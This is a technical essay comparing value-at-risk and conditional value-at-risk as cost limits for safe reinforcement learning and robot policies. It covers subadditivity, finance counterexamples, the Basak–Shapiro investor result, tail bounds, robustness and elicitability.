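Cumulative cost is a sum, and designers often know more about its parts than about the whole. One team may study a car's near misses with cyclists while another studies its behaviour at junctions. Suppose the parts are C₁, …, Cₙ and each satisfies its own limit, ρ(Cᵢ) ≤ dᵢ. If ρ is subadditive, the risk of the total is at most d₁ + … + dₙ. This is what lets a designer split d into shares and check each part on its own. The parts can be steps of an episode, hazards, or robots in a fleet. For a discounted total, positive homogeneity adds the weights: ρ(C) ≤ ρ(c₀) + γρ(c₁) + γ²ρ(c₂) + …

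The bound doesn't require knowing how the parts depend on each other, which is usually the hardest thing to find out. If two teams each test a different hazard, they learn how often each hazard causes harm, but not how often both cause harm in the same episode.

Each part's risk has to be measured under the conditions that hold when all the parts run together. Majumdar and Pavone interpret subadditivity to mean that deploying two robots at once is at most as risky as deploying them separately. This is true only if neither robot's presence changes the other's costs. If two delivery robots each pass a test alone in an empty corridor, the sum of their measured risks leaves out the risk that they collide with each other.

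Majumdar and Pavone also describe one robot as a hedge that offsets the other's losses. In finance, a gain on one holding can offset a loss on another, but safety costs are usually nonnegative, so one robot's good behavior cannot offset another's accident. The risk of the total cost can still be lower than the sum of the individual risks, because the accidents may happen in different episodes.

### Ten steps with a VaR of zero

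Suppose an episode has ten independent steps, and each produces a loss of 1 with probability 0.04 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.95 each step has a VaR of 0, because its loss is 0 with probability 0.96. If VaR were subadditive, the total loss would have a VaR of at most 0.

But the total cost of the episode is zero with probability only 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.665. It is at most 1 with probability 0.942, still short of 0.95, and at most 2 with probability 0.994, so the VaR of the total is 2. Even two steps are enough to violate subadditivity. Both have zero cost with probability 0.9216, so the VaR of their sum is 1.

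VaR at 0.95 does not reflect harms that occur less than 5% of the time, so each step, with its 4% chance of harm, has a VaR of 0. A designer who required a VaR of 0 at every step would still get a policy that causes harm in a third of its episodes.

Each step has a CVaR of 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, so the summed bound is 8. The CVaR of the total is about 2.13. The bound is valid but loose, because it has to cover every way in which the ten steps could depend on each other. Here are some of them, with the same probability of 0.04 at every step:

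| How the incidents occur | VaR of the total | CVaR of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Independently | 2 | 2.13 |
| Seven at a time, in 5.7% of episodes | 7 | 7 |
| All ten together, in 4% of episodes | 0 | 8 |

The expected total is 0.4 in every row. CVaR rises as the incidents cluster and reaches the summed bound when they all coincide, as it always does for comonotone costs. VaR rises to 7 and then drops to 0 in the last row, where the harm in a single episode is greatest. The sum of the ten VaRs is 0 in every row, so it cannot be used to tell the rows apart.

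He, Kou and Peng (2021) argue in *Risk Measures* that the upper bound subadditivity gives, the sum of the separate risks, may be too loose to be useful. In their example, a trader buys a call option on a $100 stock with a strike price of $100 and sells one with a strike price of $95. The pair can lose at most $5, but charging margin on each position separately would require about $20. They say nobody would charge the sum when the risk of the pair is easy to compute directly.

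Likewise, a designer with a simulator that includes every hazard should estimate the CVaR of the policy's total and ignore the bound, which is for cases where no such simulator exists. He and colleagues also point out that a sum of estimated risks can fall below the true risk of the total if the estimates are too low. This problem comes from the estimates, and a designer can reduce it by using a cautious upper estimate for each part.

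A designer who prefers VaR can also split a limit, but has to split the 5% as well. The total can exceed d₁ + … + dₙ only if at least one part exceeds its share. If the parts' probabilities of exceeding their shares add up to at most 0.05, the total exceeds its limit with probability at most 0.05, however the parts depend on one another. In the ten-step example, an equal split allows each step to exceed its share with probability 0.005. An incident is more likely than that, so every share has to be 1 and the bound is 10, the worst case. Giving four of the five percentage points to a single step lowers the bound to 9. Since VaR never exceeds CVaR, the 8 obtained from CVaR also bounds the total's VaR, and is tighter than both of these bounds.

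### A proof for CVaR

The minimisation formula gives a short proof that CVaR is subadditive. Write F(C, t) for the expression in its braces, so that CVaR(C) is the minimum of F(C, t) over t. Let t and t′ be values that attain the minimum for C and C′ respectively.

1. In every outcome, (C + C′ − t − t′)⁺ ≤ (C − t)⁺ + (C′ − t′)⁺.
2. Taking expectations, dividing by 1−α and adding t + t′ to both sides gives t + t′ + E[(C + C′ − t − t′)⁺]/(1−α) ≤ CVaR(C) + CVaR(C′).
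3. The left-hand side is the bill for C + C′ with a reserve of t + t′. CVaR(C + C′) is the smallest bill over all reserves, so it is no larger.

The first line holds because pooling two reserves lets a surplus in one cover a shortfall in the other. The proof requires finite means but no assumption about dependence.

The third step of the argument has no counterpart for VaR. CVaR is the smallest bill, and VaR is the reserve that produces it. The bill at any reserve is an upper bound on the smallest bill, but we can't determine from it whether the best reserve is higher or lower. In the ten-step example, the best reserve for each step is 0. A reserve of 0 for the total gives a bill of 20 × 0.4 = 8, which is a correct upper bound on the total's CVaR of 2.13. The best reserve for the total is 2, which is above the sum of the separate ones, and the argument does not rule this out.

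### When VaR is subadditive

VaR does satisfy the inequality for some families of distributions. The best known are the elliptical distributions, which include the joint normal. Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2006) note in *Can a Coherent Risk Measure be Too Subadditive?* that VaR is subadditive for these whenever α is at least 1/2.

C, C′ and their sum all have the same shape of distribution, so when the variances are finite, the VaR of each is its mean plus z standard deviations, with the same z for all three. By symmetry, z is at least 0 when α is at least 1/2. Means add exactly, and the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, so the VaR of the sum is at most the sum of the VaRs. For example, two independent normal costs with mean 10 and standard deviation 2 each have a VaR of 13.3, and their total has a VaR of 24.7, less than the 26.6 obtained by adding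 their VaRs.

The cost of a single step rarely has an elliptical distribution, because elliptical distributions are symmetric and a step usually costs nothing but occasionally costs something. The total over many independent steps can come closer. If an episode has 100 of the steps above, its VaR is 7. Two such episodes together have a VaR of 13, which is less than the sum of their separate VaRs, 14. VaR is therefore subadditive across these episodes, even though it is not subadditive across the individual steps.

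Finance researchers have a broader defence of VaR that doesn't require thin or symmetric tails. In *Fat tails, VaR and subadditivity* (2012), Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues study losses whose tails shrink like a power law, so that P(C > x) is roughly proportional to x⁻ᵃ for large x. The exponent a is the *tail index*, and a smaller index means a fatter tail. They prove that if two losses have jointly power-law tails with a common index above 1, VaR is subadditive for α close enough to 1. The losses may be dependent, as long as their extremes do not always occur in a fixed proportion to each other.

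The case of independent costs shows why the tail index a matters. Let P(C > x) = x⁻ᵃ for x ≥ 1, and let C′ be an independent copy of C. A large total almost always comes from one large cost, so P(C + C′ > x) ≈ 2x⁻ᵃ for large x. Setting this equal to 1−α and solving for x gives a VaR for the total of about 2^(1/a) times the VaR of one cost. Subadditivity requires this multiple to be at most 2, which holds when a ≥ 1. For a = 2, the multiple is about 1.41.

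The theorem applies to the true VaR. Daníelsson and colleagues also tested VaR estimated from a sample, as a training algorithm would estimate it from a batch of episodes. They simulated pairs of losses with a tail index of 3 and a correlation of 0.5. With 300 observations, the estimates violated subadditivity in 3.2% of ten million simulations at α = 0.95 and in 7.8% at α = 0.99. With 10,000 observations, the violations disappeared at both levels. The higher level is worse in small samples because the estimate depends on a handful of extreme observations. Fitting a power-law curve to the tail removed most of the violations. The sample CVaR of a total never exceeds the sum of the sample CVaRs from the same episodes, because the three-line proof still works with sample averages in place of expectations.

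Daníelsson and colleagues found that VaR at α = 0.99 never violated subadditivity among 49,141 pairs of S&P 500 stocks, using about twenty years of daily returns. An earlier version of the work, *Subadditivity Re–Examined* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2005), concluded that coherence alone is no reason to choose a more complicated measure than VaR.

He and colleagues add that the standard counterexamples depend on the confidence level. In one from Artzner and colleagues, diversifying a portfolio raises its VaR at 0.95 but lowers it from 1,000,000 to 20,800 at 0.99. The ten-step example also depends on the level. At α = 0.97 each step has a VaR of 1, so the summed bound is 10 and the total's VaR of 2 is well within it.

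This defence seems good for stock portfolios but is much weaker for a policy with a cost at every step, because long episodes contain many steps and harm at any one of them is rare. Take 1,000 independent steps, each with a 0.0001 probability of an incident that has a cost of 1. Every step has a VaR of 0 for any α up to 0.9999, yet an episode contains at least one incident with probability 0.095, so the total has a VaR of at least 1 at α = 0.95 and at every higher level. Raising α above 0.9999 would restore subadditivity, but only because each step's VaR would then be 1 and the summed bound would be 1,000, the worst case. The incident probabilities also change as the policy learns, so a value of α that avoids the problem at the start of training may not avoid it at the end.

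### Costs with an infinite mean

For some costs with an infinite mean, VaR fails subadditivity at every level. The cleanest example is the Lévy distribution, which describes the time a randomly moving quantity (a Brownian motion) takes to first reach a given distance above its start. Reaching twice that distance takes the sum of two independent times with this distribution. Because random motion spreads slowly, the time to go twice as far also has the distribution of four times the original time. So if C and C′ are independent Lévy costs with the same distribution, C + C′ has the same distribution as 4C.

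So VaR(C + C′) = 4 VaR(C) at every level, twice the subadditive limit of 2 VaR(C). For the standard Lévy distribution at α = 0.95, each cost has a VaR of about 254 and the total has a VaR of about 1,017. The multiple 2^(1/a) from the power-law calculation is also 4, because the tail index a is 1/2.

Related results cover a much wider range of losses. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves that when independent losses follow the same infinite-mean Pareto distribution, any weighted average of them is at least as likely as a single loss to exceed any given threshold, so averaging is worse for everyone who prefers smaller losses. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reviews such results and notes that for stable distributions, the family that includes the Lévy, the comparison reverses when the mean is finite.

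This problem is not specific to VaR. Any law-invariant, positively homogeneous measure gives C + C′ a risk of 4ρ(C), but subadditivity requires that risk to be at most 2ρ(C). A coherent, law-invariant measure can therefore assign a Lévy cost only zero or infinity. CVaR assigns infinity, so it satisfies the inequality but cannot help compare policies. Where diversification increases risk, as He and colleagues reasonably conclude, a measure that discourages it is working correctly.

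A robot that incurs a cost of 1 per second while wandering at random along an endless corridor until it reaches its dock would have a total cost much like this. A time limit rules out such a cost. If every step costs at most 1 and the episode has at most H steps, C cannot exceed H, so its mean and CVaR are finite. VaR then cannot fail subadditivity at every level above α. CVaR is the average of VaR over those levels, so if the VaR of a sum of costs exceeded the sum of their VaRs at all of them, the same would be true of CVaR, which the proof above rules out.

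VaR can still fail at the level the designer has chosen. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) discusses how a penalty for diversification can persist for bounded losses. For example, if the two Lévy costs are capped at 2,000, their VaRs at α = 0.95 are still about 254 each and 1,017 for the total, because the cap only affects values above 2,000. The capped costs each have a CVaR of about 1,170, and the CVaR of their total is at most twice that. Bounding the costs therefore guarantees a usable CVaR but does not make VaR subadditive.

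### Mergers and shortfalls

Dhaene and colleagues argue that a coherent measure can be too subadditive. They consider an insurer that faces a random loss X and must hold capital ρ(X). The *shortfall*, (X − ρ(X))⁺, is the part of the loss that the capital does not cover and that policyholders may have to bear. When two insurers merge, a subadditive rule lets the merged company hold less capital than the two held in total. If both businesses then have a very bad year, the merged company has less capital to cover the losses.

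They prove that the conflict is general. Suppose a regulator requires that no merger increase the total shortfall in any outcome. Then ρ(X₁ + X₂) must be at least ρ(X₁) + ρ(X₂) for every pair of losses that can exceed their capital at the same time. A subadditive measure can satisfy this only if it allows no reduction in capital for any such pair.

Requiring only that the shortfall should not rise on average does not save CVaR either. In their counterexample, X₁ is uniform between 0 and 1. X₂ equals X₁ whenever X₁ is above 0.9, and otherwise is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 0.9. At α = 0.85 each loss has a CVaR of 0.925, and their sum has a CVaR of 1.8:

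| | Capital held | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate insurers | 1.85 | 0.0056 |
| One merged insurer | 1.80 | 0.0100 |

The merger reduces capital by less than 3% and nearly doubles the average shortfall.

Capital is expensive, though, so Dhaene and colleagues think a regulator should balance the shortfall against the cost of capital. They propose that a merger should not increase the average shortfall plus ε times the capital, where ε reflects that cost. VaR at level 1−ε meets this condition, and so does any subadditive measure that is never below it, including CVaR at the same level. In the example, with ε = 0.15, the combined cost falls from 0.283 to 0.280. They also note that where VaR is subadditive, it can be too subadditive.

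Dhaene and colleagues still favour VaR for setting a single insurer's capital, because holding that amount minimises the combined cost. This is the minimisation formula again, multiplied by ε, so the minimum combined cost is ε times CVaR. They emphasise that VaR is used here to set the reserve, not to measure risk. A safety constraint needs a measure of risk, since there is usually no reserve to hold.

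Their warning about shortfalls carries over to policies in one situation, when a designer lowers the limit on the total. Suppose two hazards have limits of d₁ and d₂. If the designer keeps d₁ + d₂ as the limit for the total, the excess over that limit is never more than the sum of the two separate excesses, by the first line of the proof for CVaR. But if the designer finds that the total's CVaR is below d₁ + d₂ and lowers the limit to match, as a regulator lowers the capital of a merged insurer, the average excess over the new limit may be larger, even though the policy and the harm it causes have not changed. A designer who instead lets the policy use the room under the original limit permits more harm, but only as much as that limit already allowed.

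Other critics dispute that mergers are safe. Some cite Barings Bank, which collapsed in 1995 because of losses in its Singapore unit, and argue that the bank could have survived if the unit had been a separate company. *Bigger is not Always Safer* adds that merging banks can increase payouts from deposit insurance and spread failures through loans between banks, and concludes that regulators should reject the subadditivity axiom.

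These are good reasons to be wary of bank mergers, but they concern who pays for a loss and whether the merger changes the loss. Subadditivity compares the risk of a sum with the risks of its parts, when the parts stay the same. Legally separating the Singapore unit would have protected the rest of the bank by leaving some of the loss with the unit's creditors. A safety cost is meant to count harm to everyone, so putting a dangerous robot in a separate company does not reduce that cost. If running two systems together creates new harm, the designer has to add that harm to C as another part.

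He and colleagues also appeal to how people choose. Most people would rather take a 50% chance of losing $10,000 than lose $5,000 for certain. Suppose an urn holds equal numbers of black and red balls, and one ball is drawn. One bet loses $10,000 if the ball is black, and another loses $10,000 if it is red. Someone with this preference rates each bet as less bad than a certain loss of $5,000, yet the two together lose $10,000 for certain, so the person's risk ratings violate subadditivity. But these ratings put the risk of each bet below its expected loss, which is a strange attitude to build into a safety limit. The example also doesn't support VaR at a level near 1, which would assign $10,000 to each bet.

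### Costs that cannot be run separately

Majumdar and Pavone recommend subadditivity for robots but are unsure that it applies to every task. Their example is a humanoid robot with a cost made up of two penalties, one for leaning its torso away from the vertical and one for turning its gaze away from a target. Because the torso and gaze cannot be operated separately, the meaning of the sum of their separate risks is unclear. Majumdar and Pavone leave open whether to drop the axiom for low-level control tasks like this one.

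Dividing a limit does not require running the parts alone. If it did, the same doubt would apply to every cumulative cost, since no one can run the seventh step of an episode without the first six. When the robot performs the whole task, a designer can record the torso and gaze penalties separately and compute the CVaR of each from the same episodes. The sum of the two CVaRs is an upper bound on the CVaR of the total penalty. But the designer cannot choose one policy for the torso and another for the gaze, each within its own limit, and assume that some joint policy meets both limits.

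The case for the axiom is weaker when nobody needs to divide the limit. A designer who has the recorded episodes can measure the total as easily as the parts, so a bound on the total is redundant. The two penalties in Majumdar and Pavone's example also may not share a unit, in which case adding them is doubtful whatever risk measure is used. For a single system measured as a whole, the failure of subadditivity is a fairly weak reason to reject VaR. A better reason is that policy B's VaR does not depend on how bad its accidents are.

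## What happens when a policy is optimised against a value-at-risk limit

A VaR that misses the size of accidents gives a poor description of a finished policy. It does more damage during training, when an algorithm searches for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet a VaR limit. The argument has three premises:

1. VaR does not depend on how large the costs above it are.
2. An algorithm that maximises reward under a constraint uses any freedom the constraint leaves, if doing so raises the reward.
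3. Riskier behaviour often earns more reward, and the extra reward is often greatest where the harm is greatest.

If all three hold, the trained policy keeps its cost within the limit in 95% of episodes and puts its largest costs in the other 5%.

By definition, VaR does not depend on the size of losses beyond its threshold. Better training makes this problem worse because an algorithm that optimises well exploits the gap more fully. Whether taking a risk improves performance depends on the task. A delivery robot saves time by crossing a busy road without waiting, but a robot arm gains nothing by knocking a glass off the table.

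A VaR limit can lead to a more harmful policy than no limit. Suppose policy A causes a harm of 10 with probability 0.10 and earns a reward of 14, policy B causes a harm of 100 with probability 0.04 and earns 13, and a third policy never causes harm and earns 10.

| Constraint | Best policy | Reward | Expected cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| VaR at most 5 | B | 13 | 4 | 80 |
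| CVaR at most 20 | A | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR at most 5 | Harmless | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The VaR limit rules out A, so the algorithm moves to B because B earns more than the harmless policy. This happens even if B earns no more than A.

Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example. One controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the other has a cost of 1, 1.99 or 10¹⁰ with the same probabilities. At α = 0.7 the VaR is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so minimising VaR selects the controller with a 20% chance of a cost of ten billion. The CVaR is about 2.67 for the first and 6.7 billion for the second. A level of 0.7 is low for a safety limit, and at 0.95 VaR would rank the two correctly. But if the probabilities are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, the second controller again has the lower VaR at 0.95.

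A risk measure that is both coherent and law-invariant has to count B's accidents, because coherence includes subadditivity. Suppose there are 25 equally likely outcomes and 25 random costs, where the first cost is 100 in outcome 1 and 0 elsewhere, the second is 100 in outcome 2 and 0 elsewhere, and so on. Each has the same distribution as policy B's cost, so law invariance gives them all the same risk. Their sum is 100 in every outcome, so its risk is 100. Subadditivity then requires each cost to have a risk of at least 100/25 = 4, which is the expected cost, whereas VaR gives each a risk of 0.

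The same rearrangement works for any cost with finitely many equally likely values, so a law-invariant coherent measure of such a cost is never below E[C]. If B's accidents cost a million instead of 100, every such measure of B's cost is at least 40,000.

### An investor with a VaR limit

*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) derives this behaviour for an investor who trades continuously and maximises the expected utility of wealth at a fixed date. The only constraint is that wealth at that date must be at least some floor with probability at least 0.95. The market is complete, which means that the investor can pay a known price to receive money in any particular outcome.

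The optimal plan divides the outcomes into three groups. In good outcomes, the investor behaves much as if there were no limit. In moderately bad ones, the investor insures and ends with wealth equal to the floor. In the worst outcomes, the investor has no insurance and ends with less wealth than they would without the limit. These uninsured outcomes have a total probability of exactly 0.05. They are the ones that cost most to insure, so they are the same for every investor, regardless of wealth or attitude to risk.

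A small example with invented numbers shows why. An investor has 100 to spend, and next year will be good, middling or bad with probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Three contracts are available, each paying 1 in only one kind of year. The good-year and middling-year contracts cost 0.42 each, and the bad-year contract costs 0.16. The bad-year contract is the most expensive relative to its probability because people will pay a lot for money in a bad year.

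With logarithmic utility, the investor's best plan without a limit is to spend 60, 35 and 5 on the three contracts, in proportion to the probabilities. Under a VaR limit that allows a loss of more than 5 with probability at most 0.05, the investor has to buy 95 units of the middling-year contract for 39.9, and splits the remaining 60.1 between the good-year and bad-year contracts in the ratio 60 to 5.

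| Constraint | Wealth in a good year | Middling year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 142.9 | 83.3 | 31.3 |
| Loss above 5 with probability at most 0.05 | 132.1 | 95 | 28.9 |
| Loss never above 5 | 106.9 | 95 | 95 |

The insurance for middling years uses money that would otherwise have gone partly to bad years, so the loss in a bad year, which here is the CVaR at 0.95, rises from 68.8 to 71.1. The limit does reduce the average loss, counting gains as zero, from 9.3 to 5.3.

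Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected loss instead of VaR. Under that rule, losses are smaller than they would be with no limit. They find that, for reasonable parameter values, expected losses can be several times as large under a VaR limit as under their alternative.

They also find that if many investors have VaR limits, the stock market becomes more volatile when it is falling and less volatile when it is rising. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, build on the same model and find that such investors tend to reduce volatility, though with undesirable effects in some cases. This disagreement about market prices does not affect the result for a single investor.

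### From investors to policies

A trained policy resembles this investor in some ways and not in others.

Unlike the investor, who can move money between any two outcomes at a known price, a policy can shift losses between situations only through its actions, and only if it can tell the situations apart in time. A car that detects heavy rain can drive differently in it. If the car's worst accidents come without warning, it cannot take less care in just those cases, and the limit works better.

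The investor also has a fixed budget, so protection in one outcome leaves less for another. Without such a link between outcomes, a policy that responds to each situation separately would behave in the neglected 5% as it would with no limit, so its worst costs would not change. A required average delivery time can create the link. The policy slows down in ordinary traffic to meet the VaR limit, and it then has to make up the lost time elsewhere, including in the dangerous traffic that the limit doesn't constrain. Costs can also rise without a shared budget if the algorithm has to choose between whole gambles, as it did between A and B.

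Insuring against the worst outcomes costs the investor the most. The equivalent for a policy is the reward it gives up by keeping the cost within d. An optimiser will use the permitted 5% probability of exceeding d in the situations where compliance would lose the most reward, which are not always the most harmful ones. If braking for a pedestrian delays a vehicle by two seconds and staying out of a crowded loading bay delays it by ten minutes, the optimiser will use the 5% to enter the loading bay.

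One part of the investor's behaviour seems to carry over well to a policy that observes its running cost. Basak and Shapiro find that the VaR limit distorts behaviour most when it is still uncertain whether a loss will occur. The investor then takes large positions in shares, which pay off if conditions improve and lose heavily if they do not. For the policy, if costs are never negative and the undiscounted total has already passed d, the episode counts as over the limit whatever happens next, so the constraint gives the policy no reason to avoid further cost. Under a CVaR limit, each further unit of cost in one of the worst episodes still counts.

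The investor result also depends on prices moving smoothly. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that when prices can jump, the investor moves closer to insuring every outcome, which reduces the problem. An investor who underestimates the jumps breaks the VaR limit. The same would happen to a policy trained in a simulator that leaves out sudden events.

The investor result supports the argument about policies but does not prove it for any particular task. It does show that a value-at-risk limit can increase the worst losses even when the investor dislikes losses, knows all the probabilities and obeys the limit exactly.

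### The tail bound from CVaR

If costs are never negative, a CVaR limit restricts large costs of every size. If CVaR(C) ≤ d, then for every x above d,

P(C ≥ x) ≤ (1−α)d/x.

To see why, let q be the probability that C is at least x. If q were more than 1−α, every episode in the worst 1−α share would have C of at least x, so CVaR would be at least x, which is above the limit d. So q is at most 1−α, and all the episodes with C of at least x lie in the worst share. The other episodes in that share have C of at least 0, so CVaR is at least qx/(1−α). Since CVaR is at most d, q is at most (1−α)d/x.

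With d = 20 and α = 0.95, the two kinds of limit allow these probabilities:

| Cost of at least | Highest probability under VaR ≤ 20 | Highest probability under CVaR ≤ 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.000001 |

An expected-cost limit of 1 would give the same bound as the CVaR limit, because P(C ≥ x) is at most E[C]/x. But it would also rule out a steady cost of 4, which the CVaR limit allows.

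CVaR still leaves an optimiser free to make a loss larger if the loss also becomes rarer. A loss of 20 with probability 0.05, a loss of 100 with probability 0.01 and a loss of a million with probability one in a million all have a CVaR of 20. In an argument against CVaR, He and colleagues use a similar example, in which a rare loss grows without limit while CVaR stays the same because the loss becomes rarer to match. They conclude that CVaR may reveal no more about extreme losses than the *median shortfall*, which is the median of the worst 1−α share of outcomes, and they recommend using the median shortfall instead.

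Median shortfall and CVaR constrain a learned policy very differently. The median shortfall at α = 0.95 is VaR at 0.975, so it catches policy B's accidents but would miss the same accidents at a probability of 0.02, however severe they were. Under a CVaR limit, an accident can become ten times worse only if its probability falls by a factor of ten.

### Jumps and flat stretches

VaR is also awkward for an algorithm to optimise against. Suppose a change in the policy affects only the probability p of an accident that causes a loss of 100. VaR is 0 while p is at most 0.05 and 100 when p is higher. As p rises from 0.01 to 0.05, an algorithm that follows the slope of VaR gets no signal that the policy is becoming more dangerous. The constraint then fails suddenly when p passes 0.05. CVaR is 2,000p up to p = 0.05, so it rises steadily over the same range.

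CVaR stays at 100 when p is above 0.05, so for a policy that crashes in half its episodes, the slope of CVaR is zero until p falls below 0.05. The expected cost, 100p, falls whenever p does, which is one reason to begin training with an expected-cost penalty before switching to CVaR.

Sampling makes the jump worse. Suppose p is 0.045, so that the true VaR is 0, and the algorithm estimates it from batches of 200 episodes. The estimate is 0 if a batch contains at most ten accidents and 100 if it contains eleven or more, which happens in about 29% of batches. One extra accident can therefore move the estimate from 0 to 100. The CVaR estimate is 10 times the number of accidents, up to a maximum of 100, so one extra accident raises it by at most 10.

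VaR is also not convex, so averaging two acceptable costs can give an unacceptable one. If two accidents that cost 100 each have probability 0.04 and never coincide, each cost has a VaR of 0 but their average has a VaR of 50. The same difficulty arises in Basak and Shapiro, where the VaR constraint makes the investor's problem non-concave. Non-convexity matters less for learned policies, which usually have no guarantee of a global optimum under CVaR either, so for them the jump is the bigger practical fault.

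### One catastrophe that either happens or does not

The case against VaR depends on costs that vary in size. Suppose instead that C is 1 if a particular catastrophe happens during the episode, with probability p, and 0 otherwise. Then

CVaR(C) = min(1, p/(1−α)).

Every law-invariant measure assigns this cost a value that depends only on p, and if the measure is monotone, the value never falls as p rises. Limiting the risk is then the same as limiting p. A designer who wants p to be at most 0.001 can require a VaR of 0 at α = 0.999, a CVaR of at most 0.02 at α = 0.95, or an expected cost of at most 0.001. All three admit the same policies, so coherence adds nothing. An optimiser will push p up to the limit in every case, but it cannot make the accident in the tail any larger.

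Roboticists use limits of this kind. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train policies in simulation under a limit on the probability that the robot leaves a safe set of states at any time in an episode. They then transfer the policies to a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training. Their theory bounds, with high probability, how far a policy can exceed the limit during training. The bound depends on the bias of the estimates and on a sampling error that shrinks with more episodes. They acknowledge that the practical version does not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

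Mestres and colleagues note that their limit is not equivalent to the usual limit on expected cumulative cost. If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, a policy that takes 100 unsafe steps in one episode out of 1,000 has an expected cost of 0.1, the same as a policy that takes one unsafe step in one episode out of ten. But the first policy leaves the safe set with probability 0.001, and the second with probability 0.1. A designer can remove the difference by assigning a cost only to the first unsafe step, provided the policy's state records whether one has already occurred.

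This defence of VaR works only if the catastrophe can't happen more than once and is always equally bad. A collision with "an obstacle" may not qualify if the obstacle can be a traffic cone or a child. The limit must also cover the whole episode, because ten steps that each pass a VaR test can fail it when taken together.

He and colleagues also report an axiomatic argument for VaR that does not need a yes-or-no event. A limit is *surplus invariant* if whether a policy passes depends only on the overruns, the amounts by which episodes exceed d. Under some technical conditions, a limit that is surplus invariant and law-invariant must be a VaR limit if multiplying every C − d by a positive number never changes whether the policy passes.

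CVaR fails this test. Policy B has a CVaR of 80, so it passes a limit of 80. If the accident-free episodes had a cost of 70 instead of 0, the overruns would stay the same, but the CVaR would rise to 94 and the policy would exceed the limit. There is a good case for surplus invariance in banking, because the surplus in good outcomes belongs to the shareholders and does not help the people a bankrupt bank cannot pay. In a safety constraint, though, a cost of 70 is harm even if it is within the limit, so counting it seems right.

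If costs below d don't matter, a designer can limit the expected overrun, E[(C − d)⁺]. This limit is surplus invariant and accounts for the size of accidents. It doesn't satisfy the scaling condition, since doubling the overruns can make a passing policy fail.

### Extreme samples

VaR is defined even when the mean cost is infinite and CVaR is useless, but this can't happen if episodes have a time limit and the cost per step is capped. VaR's advantage with imperfect data is harder to dismiss.

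Suppose a designer runs 1,000 episodes and a logging error records a cost of one million for one episode. CVaR at 0.95 is the average of the 50 worst episodes, so the error adds about 20,000 to it. VaR rises at most to the next larger recorded cost. He et al. compare the two measures by their *breakdown point*, the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. In large samples, the breakdown point is 1−α for VaR and zero for CVaR.

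They also report a result by Cont, Deguest and Scandolo about the standard statistical requirement that a small change in the cost distribution should change the distribution of the estimate only slightly. VaR meets this requirement whenever the quantile at level α is unique, but CVaR never does. Every law-invariant coherent measure has the same problem, because it must give larger observations at least as much weight as smaller ones, so a single bad record can move it without limit.

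Bank regulators care about this because banks use their own models. Two banks with the same portfolio should hold about the same capital, even if their models differ in ways that no data can settle. He and colleagues cite work showing that 5,000 daily observations, about twenty years of trading, can be too few to tell an exponential tail from a power-law tail. CVaR depends on that difference much more than VaR does. A regulator of driving software would face the same problem if it accepted test results from each company's own simulator.

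For safety, however, an extreme episode may be the most informative one in the sample. Robust statistics discount it as probable contamination, and the property that makes VaR robust also makes it insensitive to B's accidents. A designer can usually replay an extreme simulated episode to check whether it is genuine. If the total cost cannot exceed H, the effect of one false record among n episodes on the estimated CVaR is also limited, to at most H/(n(1−α)).

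VaR is also least robust for the policies an optimiser is likely to choose. Embrechts and other researchers had objected that VaR can be unstable when the dependence between risks is unknown. According to He and colleagues, though, this happens only at levels where the quantile jumps, and a distribution has at most countably many of those. A bank's portfolio is unlikely to have a jump at exactly 0.95. But an algorithm that uses its full 5% allowance raises the accident probability to 0.05, which creates a jump at exactly that level.

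### Comparing forecasts

Somebody who forecasts risk needs a way to tell good forecasts from bad ones. Suppose a forecaster predicts x, the episode then costs C, and a scoring function s(x, C) assigns a penalty. Statisticians call a risk measure *elicitable* if, for some scoring function, the expected penalty is lowest exactly when x is the true risk. One can then rank competing forecasts by their average penalty. For VaR, one such function is

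s(x, C) = α(C − x) if C > x, and (1−α)(x − C) otherwise.

At α = 0.95, a forecast that is too low costs 19 times as much per unit as one that is too high. For policy B, a forecast of 0 has an expected penalty of 0.04 × 0.95 × 100 = 3.8 and a forecast of 100 has one of 0.96 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.8, so the correct VaR of 0 wins. This is closely related to the minimisation formula for CVaR. Dividing the expected penalty by 1−α gives

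x + E[(C − x)⁺]/(1−α) − E[C],

which is the expected bill with a reserve of x, minus a constant. The best forecast of VaR is therefore the best reserve.

CVaR on its own is not elicitable, as Gneiting showed in 2011. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, explains why. If two cost distributions have the same risk and a coin toss decides which applies, an elicitable measure must give the mixture that risk too. A forecast's expected penalty under the mixture is the average of its expected penalties under the two distributions, so a forecast that minimises both also minimises the average. Policy B has a CVaR of 80, and so does a certain cost of 80. An even mixture of the two costs 100 with probability 0.02, 80 with probability 0.50 and 0 otherwise, so its CVaR is (0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 80)/0.05 = 88 rather than 80.

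Ziegel then asks which law-invariant coherent measures are elicitable, and finds that the only ones are *expectiles*. For a cost C and a level τ between 1/2 and 1, the expectile is the number x that solves

τE[(C − x)⁺] = (1−τ)E[(x − C)⁺].

The expectile at τ = 1/2 is the mean. At τ = 0.95, it is the level at which the expected overrun is one nineteenth of the expected amount by which episodes fall below it. The 0.95 expectile is 6.8 for policy A and 44.2 for policy B, so B is much riskier by this measure, as it is by CVaR. The expectile is harder to explain than CVaR because it isn't the average of any identifiable group of episodes.

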